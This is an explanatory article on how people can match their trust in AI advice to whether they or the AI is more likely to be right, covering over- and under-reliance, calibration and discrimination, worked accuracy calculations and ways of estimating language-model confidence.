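# Adjusting human trust in AI advice to whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right

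## What it means to trust an AI advisor the right amount

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends an answer while a person makes the final decision. Examples include a program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor and a model that scores loan applications for a bank clerk to approve or refuse. A chat assistant is also an advisor when someone asks it a question and has to act on the reply. The person and the AI both make mistakes, but not always on the same cases. Accepting every recommendation would make the person exactly as accurate as the AI, while ignoring them all would leave the person's accuracy unchanged. To be more accurate than either alone, the person has to rely on the AI when it is more likely to be right and on their own judgement otherwise.

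Researchers study this problem under several names, including trust calibration, appropriate trust and appropriate reliance. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) traced the topic back to the 1980s in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* and found that the field still has no single definition of appropriate trust. The terms therefore need defining first.

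### The setting and its terms

In many experiments, a person sees a case and gives an initial answer, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes this as a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge. Without the initial answer, nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice or had reached the same conclusion alone.

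*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes a task simple enough to illustrate the definitions. Participants read profiles from 1994 census data and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. One profile described a married 50-year-old man who worked 40 hours a week in an executive or managerial job. Suppose a participant first answers "below" and the AI answers "above".

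*Trust* is the participant's belief that the AI will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain. Here, it is the belief that the model is a good judge of incomes. *Reliance* is what the participant does with the advice, for example changing "below" to "above". The two often don't match. Someone may think highly of the model and still keep their own answer because they know what managers in that trade earn. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on people who ask language models about health, makes the same distinction. It describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a case-by-case judgement that also depends on people's confidence in themselves. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) reviewed studies that had measured both trust and actual dependence on automation. The average correlation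 was only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation, though researchers dispute how best to measure trust.

*Over-reliance* means adopting AI advice that is wrong, as when the participant switches to "above" and the man earned less. *Under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is right, as when the participant stays with "below" and the man earned more. Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts it only where the people already had the right answer. The teams switched to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of such cases, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped.

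The *correctness likelihood* of a person or AI is the probability that they answer a particular case correctly. If a participant gets six in ten similar profiles right, their correctness likelihood is 60%. *Calibrated confidence* is stated confidence that matches how often the person or AI is right. Zhang and colleagues told some participants that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar individuals. An N of 7 is calibrated if the model gets seven in ten of those individuals right.

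Calibration does not guarantee *discrimination*, which is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. A model with 70% confidence on every profile and 70% accuracy is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a person choose which answers to doubt. A model with 90% confidence and accuracy on half the profiles, and 50% on the other half, is also right 70% of the time overall, but its confidence gives the person a reason to be careful with the second half.

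A *complementary case* is one that either the person or the AI gets right, but not both. On a yes-or-no question, every disagreement is a complementary case. *Complementary performance* is joint accuracy higher than either the person or the AI achieves alone. In the income experiment, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, so a joint accuracy of 72% would have been better than the people's alone but would not have been complementary performance.

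Over-reliance, as defined here, is an outcome, and one bad outcome does not show that anybody reasoned badly. If the AI is right 90% of the time on some kind of case and the person 60%, the person should follow the AI, and will then adopt wrong advice about one time in ten. *Automation bias*, one cause of over-reliance, is a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including evidence that the suggestion is wrong. For example, the participant might have good grounds for answering "below" but drop them because the computer's answer was "above". Mehrotra and colleagues cite early studies in which users of computer-based decision aids accepted advice that was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. People can also err in the opposite direction and stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

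### Why the AI's confidence cannot settle the matter alone

Under a *threshold rule*, people follow the AI when its confidence exceeds a fixed value and otherwise decide for themselves. The rule ignores people's own ability, so it does not ensure the right amount of trust even when the AI's confidence is calibrated.

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question with 60% confidence, and that its confidence is calibrated. A person who is right half the time on questions of this kind would get about 50 out of 100 right alone and about 60 by following the AI, so they should rely on it. A person who is right 80% of the time should not, because following the AI would reduce their correct answers from about 80 to about 60. No single confidence threshold for following the AI suits both people. At a threshold of 70%, the first person would wrongly ignore the AI, and at 55%, the second would wrongly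 follow it. The same problem occurs at higher confidence levels, since a specialist who is right 95% of the time would do worse by deferring to an AI that is 85% confident.

The example calls for a *comparison rule*, under which a person relies on whichever party has the higher estimated likelihood of being right on the case. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) asked whether designers should still encourage people to doubt an AI that is unlikely to be right when those people are even less likely to be right themselves. They then tested the comparison rule in an experiment.

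The income experiment had already shown this difficulty. Participants who could see the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, so their trust was better calibrated, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Zhang and colleagues found that people were, on average, less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence. Even when its confidence was near 50% and participants had reason to doubt it, their own answers were no better on average. The participants were crowd workers with a short training session, and experts with knowledge the model lacked might have done better.

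One could argue that people know their own abilities and will compare them with the AI's figure once they see it. They do seem to attempt something like this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to infer. Participants answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. Each additional point of self-confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with theirs.

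Participants' self-confidence was the problem. They had solved only 37.0% of the puzzles unaided, but their mean confidence was 3.66 out of 5. The screen showed the AI's past accuracy as roughly 76%. After seeing its answers, participants reached 49.8%, an improvement that still left much of the available help unused. The sample is small and the analysis of self-confidence was exploratory, but the results fit Ma and colleagues' wider concern that people's sense of their own ability is often a poor guide to their chance of being right.

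### The origins in research on automation

The idea of giving a job to whoever does it best is older than AI advice. In engineering, deciding how to divide work between people and machines is called function allocation. One of its traditional strategies, according to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), is to assign each function to the most capable agent, human or machine. This also involves comparing the two, but the designer does so once, for a whole function. The designer's choice doesn't determine what an operator will do when the machine is running and the operator can switch it off.

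John Lee and Neville Moray studied that question in work published in 1992 and 1994. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could choose between manual and automatic control, while the experimenters introduced faults. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), on which the papers were based, covers four experiments. The first tracked trust over time and found that a fault reduced it over several trials and that it also took time to recover.

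In the second experiment, Lee also examined operators' confidence in their own manual control. Operators with little trust in the automatic controllers and high confidence in themselves tended to run the plant by hand, while those with low self-confidence tended to use the automatic controllers. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the plant's three controllers. The same kind of model also described operators' choices in the third experiment, which used different faults. In the fourth, operators monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them.

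Those percentages are high, but habit and inertia account for some of the fit. The model included a term for each operator's standing preference, and time-series models of this type also use past values to predict the next one. The main finding has still held up reasonably well. Patton thought several older studies of optional automation were too small, or manipulated too many things at once, to support firm conclusions, and ran a new experiment in which 155 undergraduates dispatched trucks in a simulated warehouse and could turn an automatic alert on or off. Higher trust and lower self-confidence were again associated with more use of the automation.

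These results show that, in practice, operators hand over control when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. Under the comparison rule, they should hand over when the machine is more likely than they are to be right. Their behaviour will match the rule only if their trust and self-confidence reflect those actual chances, and there is evidence that they do not. In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

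*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the early work, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. It treated reliance as behaviour that trust guides but does not determine. Following earlier authors, Lee and See called relying on automation too much misuse and relying on it too little disuse. Their example of misuse was the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse was operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

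Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that level and tends to produce misuse, while distrust falls below it and tends to produce disuse. (Calibrated *trust* is a property of the person, whereas calibrated *confidence* is a property of a stated probability.) Trust also needs resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, because trust can match capability on average without tracking such differences. A doctor's trust has poor resolution if the doctor feels nearly the same about a system that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time.

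Trust also needs to be specific. Functional specificity means trusting particular parts of a system separately, so a doctor might trust a program on fractures and distrust it on tumours. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system's capability changes from one moment or situation to the next. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers was to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

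### From the whole system to the single case

Temporal specificity points towards judging each case separately, and some early experiments attached a confidence level to individual pieces of advice. In one of them, *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994), people were more likely to accept an automated diagnosis, even a wrong one, when its displayed confidence was higher. They also examined less of the other information before deciding. So a confidence figure can change how much people rely on advice without making them better at catching errors.

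Machine learning made a probability for each prediction routinely available. Research on automation had mostly examined how far operators trusted a controller and how that trust rose and fell with its faults. Zhang and colleagues asked whether people could tell which of the same model's predictions to trust, and insisted that this was a different goal from raising trust. They pointed to an earlier study in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Information about the AI made people accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, and accuracy rose only because the AI was so much better than they were. If the person and the AI had similar ability, accepting more of its answers indiscriminately would achieve little.

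Working at the level of the case also makes heavier demands on the designer. An overall accuracy figure will no longer do for the AI. Nor will it do for the person, whose chance of being right varies from case to case as well, and who usually comes with no probability attached. The work falls into steps, in this order:

1. Check that there is something to gain, which requires enough cases that one party gets right and the other gets wrong.
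2. Estimate the AI's correctness likelihood on the case at hand.
3. Estimate the person's correctness likelihood on the same case.
4. Turn the two estimates into a rule for whom to rely on.
5. Present the advice in a way that leads people to follow the rule.
6. Adjust the presentation to how much the person trusts the AI at that moment.
7. Test whether reliance now follows the rule, and whether decisions have improved.
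8. Repeat the checks while the system is in use, because the AI, the people and the cases all change.

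## Checking whether better-placed trust could improve decisions

Choosing well between a person and an AI can improve decisions only on cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If a doctor and a diagnostic program miss the same tumours, the doctor will miss them whether or not he or she trusts the program. Designers can estimate the possible gain before they change anything. They take past cases with known answers, ask people like the intended users to answer without help, run the AI on the same cases, and count how often each was right.

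### Four kinds of case

Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 cases right and an AI gets 80. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the AI is right just as often on the cases the person misses as on the others. The counts would then be:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

In 56 cases both are right, and in 6 both are wrong, so it makes no difference whom the person trusts. The other 38 are complementary cases, of which only the person gets 14 right and only the AI gets 24 right. Someone who always relied on the right party would reach 56 + 14 + 24 = 94 correct answers. This is the most that better-placed trust can achieve here, and it is 14 points above the AI alone.

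On a yes-or-no question, the person and the AI agree whenever they are both wrong, so the person gets no warning. With more possible answers, they can give different wrong answers, so a disagreement no longer means that one of them is right.

The counts need a reasonably large sample. If only the person is right in 28 of 200 test cases, the best estimate is 14%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 19%. The ceiling also treats all mistakes as equally serious. In cancer screening, a missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy, so a designer should look at which cases fall into each cell as well as how many.

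### How accurate an advised person would be

Nobody reaches the ceiling, because people have to decide whom to trust without knowing who is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the accuracy a person will actually reach with advice. It uses four quantities:

- P, the person's accuracy without advice
- A, the AI's accuracy
- R, the rate at which the person adopts correct advice that contradicts their own answer
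- W, the rate at which the person adopts wrong advice that contradicts their own answer

If the two parties' errors are independent, and people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, then

advised accuracy = P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − W) + (1 − P) × A × R

The first term covers cases that the person and the AI both get right. The second covers cases where only the person is right and they reject the AI's advice. The third covers cases where only the AI is right and the person takes its advice.

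Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. When the AI correctly contradicted people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, so W was 20%. Some of the datasets lacked the same person's answers before and after advice, so the researchers inferred these rates by comparing people who had advice with people who did not.

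At these rates, the person in the example would get

56 + (14 × 0.80) + (24 × 0.34) = 56 + 11.2 + 8.2 = 75.4

or about 75 cases right. The advice has helped, since the person alone would have got 70. But the AI alone would have got 80.

To beat the AI's score of 80, a person who still rejects 80% of wrong advice would have to adopt more than about 53% of correct opposing advice, up from 34%. Their score is 56 + 11.2 + 24R, where R is the share of correct opposing advice they adopt, and it equals 80 when R is 12.8 ÷ 24. Getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes would not be enough by itself. If the person rejected all wrong advice but still adopted only 34% of the correct advice, they would score about 78.

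The formula is a simplification, but its prediction was close for an experiment outside the ten datasets. Given the adoption rates of 34% and 20% in the visual-puzzle study described earlier, the formula predicts an advised accuracy of about 51%. Participants reached 49.8%.

Trusting the AI more would raise W as well as R, unless the person also got better at telling good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues measure this ability with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. It equals z(R) − z(W), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who adopts correct and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, and rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43, which is low. At that d′, the person in the example would do best by adopting about 93% of correct opposing advice and 85% of wrong opposing advice. They would then get 80.4 cases right, barely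 more than the AI alone and far fewer than 94. Most of the possible improvement therefore requires some way of telling which advice to doubt.

### When both find the same cases hard

The assumption that errors are independent is often false. A blurred photograph of a mole, for example, is difficult for both a dermatologist and a program. Suppose the person and the AI still get 70 and 80 cases right, but are now both wrong in 14 cases instead of 6. The products in the formula no longer apply, so the calculation has to use the observed count in each cell.

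| Per 100 cases | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 64 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 6 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 14 |
| Ceiling | 94 | 86 |
| Advised person, at the measured rates | 75.4 | 74.2 |
| Adoption of correct opposing advice needed to match the AI | 53% | 70% |

The advised person's score hardly changes, but beating the AI is now much harder because the person can correct it in only 6 cases. With accuracies of 70% and 80%, both parties could be wrong in anywhere from 0 to 20 cases, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 100 down to 80. To find out whether there is anything to gain, a designer has to count the cases in each cell, because the two accuracies alone are not enough to work it out.

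How much better-placed trust could improve decisions varies a good deal between studies. A study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written patient cases found that groups combining doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to doctors and AI making systematically different errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found less room for improvement when they tested a language model in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Only 8.9% of the items were ones that the AI got wrong and people got right.

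### What people and AI have achieved together

The largest review of such experiments suggests that the gap between the ceiling and actual performance is typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review reports the resulting 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

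The average combines two opposite results. The combination outperformed both people and the AI alone when people were the better of the two, with an effect of +0.46, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, with an effect of −0.54. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

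In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. This is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

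Part of the split arises because people who mostly keep their own answers lose less when those answers are the better ones. Under the formula, if the person in the worked example had been right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, the same habits would have produced 80.0% accuracy, matching the better party alone. In the original example, the advised person fell almost 5 points short of the better party. But this effect cannot explain the result of the bird task, where average habits would have given only about 81%. To reach 90%, those participants probably had to be much better than usual at telling good advice from bad, as Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation implies.

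The experiments' results varied enormously, and the factors that the review examined explain only some of the variation. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, had an average effect of +0.19, but this was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A human-AI combination that is slightly less accurate than the AI alone may still be worth having where the law requires a human decision, or where people catch rare and very serious errors.

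A newer analysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for hope. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were correct, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the papers gave such feedback. The average effect, again compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

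None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, and the +0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes, so something else about those studies may be responsible. The result is still a reason not to treat the adoption rates of 34% and 20% as fixed, since they describe people who mostly had little experience with the AI they were using. Feedback also requires people to learn the right answer soon after the decision, and a bank clerk who approves a ten-year loan will not.

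### When the AI is far ahead

All the experiments in the 2024 review predate mid-2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. On many tasks they now perform much better than the people they advise, which changes how far better-placed trust can improve decisions.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of physicians who question a patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises, in which the AI or a physician started with a short summary and had to ask for every further detail. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of cases, compared with 36% for general practitioners and general internists with access to reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases,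 the system scored 80%, about 1.7 times the physicians' accuracy.

The AI did not advise the physicians in this comparison, but the two accuracies are enough for a rough calculation. If the errors were independent, both parties would be right in about 30 cases out of 100, only the AI in 53, only the physician in 6, and neither in 11. Choosing the right answer whenever either party had it would therefore give 89% accuracy. A physician who accepted every answer from the AI would score 83%, so perfect judgement about when to overrule it would add at most 6 points. A physician with the average habits from the ten datasets would score about 53%, which is 17 points better than without the AI and 30 points worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI while still rejecting 80% of its wrong advice, physicians would have to adopt about 91% of its correct advice when it contradicted them.

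So when the AI is this far ahead, under-reliance is much more harmful than over-reliance. Encouraging general scepticism would make decisions worse, and asking the person to weigh up every case makes sense only if they are better than the AI on some identifiable group of cases. The figure of 6 is a guess, as the published accuracies are compatible with anything from 0 to 17 in 100.

The size of the lead also depends on which doctors are compared. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, specialists or teams from several disciplines would normally handle cases this complex, and the comparison did not include them. If errors were independent, a specialist who got 70% of the cases right would be right where the system was wrong in about 12 cases out of 100, twice as many as the generalist. Doctors on a ward can also examine the patient and may notice things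 a written case leaves out. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. To find out whether its doctors could add anything, a clinic would have to fill in the four cells with results from its own doctors and patients.

### A rival to advice

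If people are poor at judging advice, one option is to use a procedure that does not require them to judge it. Berger and colleagues propose one called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer a question without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers, also without seeing the AI's answer, and that answer is final. The people need to be good at the task, but they do not need to know when to trust the AI.

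In the worked example, the first person and the AI disagree in 38 cases out of 100. If the second person also has a 70% chance of being right on each case, the tree gets 56 + (38 × 0.70) = 82.6 cases right, compared with 75.4 for the advised person and 80 for the AI.

This is too optimistic, because people tend to find the same cases hard. In the ten datasets, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. With these rates, the tree gets about 79.6 right in the example, which is still 4 points better than advice but no longer better than the AI alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper, reaches a similar conclusion by varying the overlap mathematically. The tree does best when the person and the AI are similarly accurate but make different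 errors. When people's answers closely match each other's and the AI's, the tree can beat at most one of the AI and a majority vote of three people.

The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The data covered more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tree also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with advice that came with explanations or similar help. The three comparisons it lost came from a study of fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right only 51% of the time, so the second person did little better than chance.

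These results come from a simulation. The researchers took answers that people had given without AI help and paired them up in every possible way. In a real clinic, a doctor called in to break a tie would know that colleagues had disagreed about the case and might treat it differently.

When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than people with no AI. The tree was more accurate than advised people overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those two differences from advised people stayed the same, the tree would become less accurate than them once the AI was right on fewer than about 53% of cases. An AI that is accurate on average can fall below that level on an unfamiliar type of case, such as scans from a new machine, and the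 tree has no special protection against this.

The extra accuracy also takes more time, since a second person had to step in on 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In six datasets, the earlier paper found that the tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than a three-person majority vote. But it takes more human time than advice does, and someone using an AI alone has no colleague to break the tie.

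When a second person breaks the tie, their accuracy matters. In the studies that allowed the comparison, a tie-breaker from the most accurate third of participants made the tree 5.6 to 17 points more accurate than advice, with the largest gain when the first person was from the least accurate third. With a tie-breaker from the least accurate third, the tree was 1 to 3.3 points less accurate than advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors give the first answer and call on a senior doctor only when the AI disagrees.

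## Estimating how likely the AI is to be right

The comparison rule requires the AI's correctness likelihood on the case at hand. Most AI systems already produce a score that looks like a probability. A program that classifies skin lesions might give "melanoma" a score of 0.95, but it won't necessarily be right in 95% of the cases where it gives that score, and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. To find out how often the AI is right at a given score, a designer has to compare past scores with past results.

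### From a score to a probability

Suppose an AI answered 100 yes-or-no cases with known answers and got 70 right. To keep the arithmetic short, assume it gives only three different scores.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Share right | Gap (points) | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 2 |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 | 6 |
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 | 4 |
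| All | 100 | 70 | 70% | | 12 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the share of cases the AI got right against its stated confidence, with one point per group. A calibrated AI's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the AI is overconfident. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and the share right, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 12 percentage points. Real confidence scores can take any value, so the designer has to choose how wide to make the groups, which affects the result.

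The *Brier score* can be calculated without groups. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 95% confidence, a right answer adds 0.0025 to the sum being averaged and a wrong answer adds 0.9025. Lower scores are better, and the AI in the table scores 0.207.

Three common methods correct the scores. Each learns its correction from cases that the designer kept out of the AI's training.

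- *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(as + b)), where s is the raw score and the data determine a and b.
- *Temperature scaling* divides the model's logits, the raw outputs that it converts into probabilities, by a single number. Dividing by 1.7 would turn the table's 60%, 80% and 95% into about 56%, 69% and 85%.
- *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. If a higher-scoring group did worse than a lower-scoring one, it merges the two and gives both their average. This flexibility makes it more likely to fit noise when cases are few.

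These corrections work well on data similar to the data they were fitted to. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to forecast rain in Australia. Its ECE was 8.9 points, which Platt scaling reduced to 3.8 and isotonic regression to 0.8. The Brier score improved much less, from 0.153 to 0.142 with isotonic regression, and accuracy stayed just under 80%. Recalibration brings the model's stated confidence closer to how often it is right, but adds no information about which forecasts are wrong.

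### Perfectly calibrated and no help

An AI that gives 70% confidence to every case and gets 70% of them right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore also uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it does so perfectly.

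A person who is right in 75% of cases, whatever confidence the AI displays, might follow the AI only when that confidence is above 75%.

| Confidence shown | ECE (points) | Brier score | AUROC | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every case | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 60%, 80% or 95% (raw) | 12 | 0.207 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 50%, 65% or 85% (recalibrated) | 0 | 0.192 | 0.67 | 79% |

When every case has a score of 70%, the person never follows the AI and gains nothing. With the raw scores, they follow it on the 80 cases marked 80% or 95% and get 60 of those right. They get 15 of the other 20 right on their own, so the total is again 75. With the recalibrated scores, they follow the AI only on the top 40 cases, getting 34 of those and 45 of the other 60 right, for a total of 79. This gain requires both calibration and discrimination, and recalibration can provide only calibration.

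### When a less accurate AI gives better help

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call an AI's discrimination its *metacognitive sensitivity* and show that it can matter more than accuracy. They asked 110 people to watch three-second animations of moving dots and pick the most common of four colours. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, had the chance to revise their own answer, and then learned the right colour. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs.

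The last column below shows what a formula from the same paper predicts for an ideal decision-maker who is right 55% of the time, roughly the participants' average before they received advice.

| AI accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
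| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People using an AI that was right 55% of the time reached 78% accuracy, higher than people using one that was right 66% of the time but whose confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones less reliably (an AUROC of 0.89 or less). The less accurate AI's confidence almost always showed people when it was wrong, so they could use their own judgement in those cases.

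The formula makes this precise. Let h be the person's chance of being right, A the AI's accuracy, and d the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The person should switch to the AI once its confidence implies a better chance than h, so that

joint accuracy = h × [A × Φ(r) + (1 − A) × Φ(r + d)] + A × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(A)] ÷ d − d ÷ 2, logit(x) is ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switching point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong ones that do. When h and A are both 55% and AUROC is 0.99, d is 3.29. Only 5% of the AI's right answers fall below the switching point, but 95% of its wrong ones do. Joint accuracy is then 0.55 × (0.55 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.95) + 0.55 × 0.95, or about 77%.

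Someone who can only guess should choose the more accurate AI, because their own answer is not a useful alternative. Few designers will face such a stark choice between accuracy and sensitivity. Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of open language models on a reading test and found a correlation of 0.84 between the two. An AUROC of 0.99 is also far higher than language models usually achieve.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

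A classifier gives each possible answer a score that can serve as a measure of confidence. A language model writes free text and can word the same answer in many ways, so the designer needs another source for a confidence score.

The simplest method is to ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is right. A percentage is easier to check than a verbal hedge such as "probably", and the method works even when the company keeps the model's internals private. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 leading models of 2025 and early 2026. Its 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

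Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its stated confidences were around 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and wording questions. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these rankings do not measure calibration alone.

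Some models' stated confidence barely distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that handle images as well as text, some of them small and old. The models gave the maximum confidence 80.7% of the time, whether or not they were right. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for a method that uses the probability the model assigns to its answer being true.

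Another approach is to ask the AI the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. If eight of ten answers match, the confidence is 80%. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B answered questions about tables. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, little better than chance. Using agreement among five answers instead raised the AUROC to 0.75 and cut the ECE from 30 points to 10.

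Reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, show a different pattern. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three mid-sized open models on 17 tasks. Average AUROC was as follows:

| Signal | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
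| Stated confidence, 8 answers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, 8 answers | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined, 2 answers | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both combined, 8 answers | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The combined signal is the average of the agreement rate and the mean confidence stated with the most common answer. If two answers match, with stated confidences of 80% and 90%, the agreement is 100%, the mean is 85% and the signal is 92.5%. If they differ, agreement drops to 50%, which lowers the signal. With only two answers, the combined signal had a higher AUROC than either measure alone did with eight. It still needs recalibrating before it can be read as a probability, because AUROC measures only how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC also varies by subject, and in law it reached only 0.57 for stated confidence from one answer and 0.65 for the combined signal from two.

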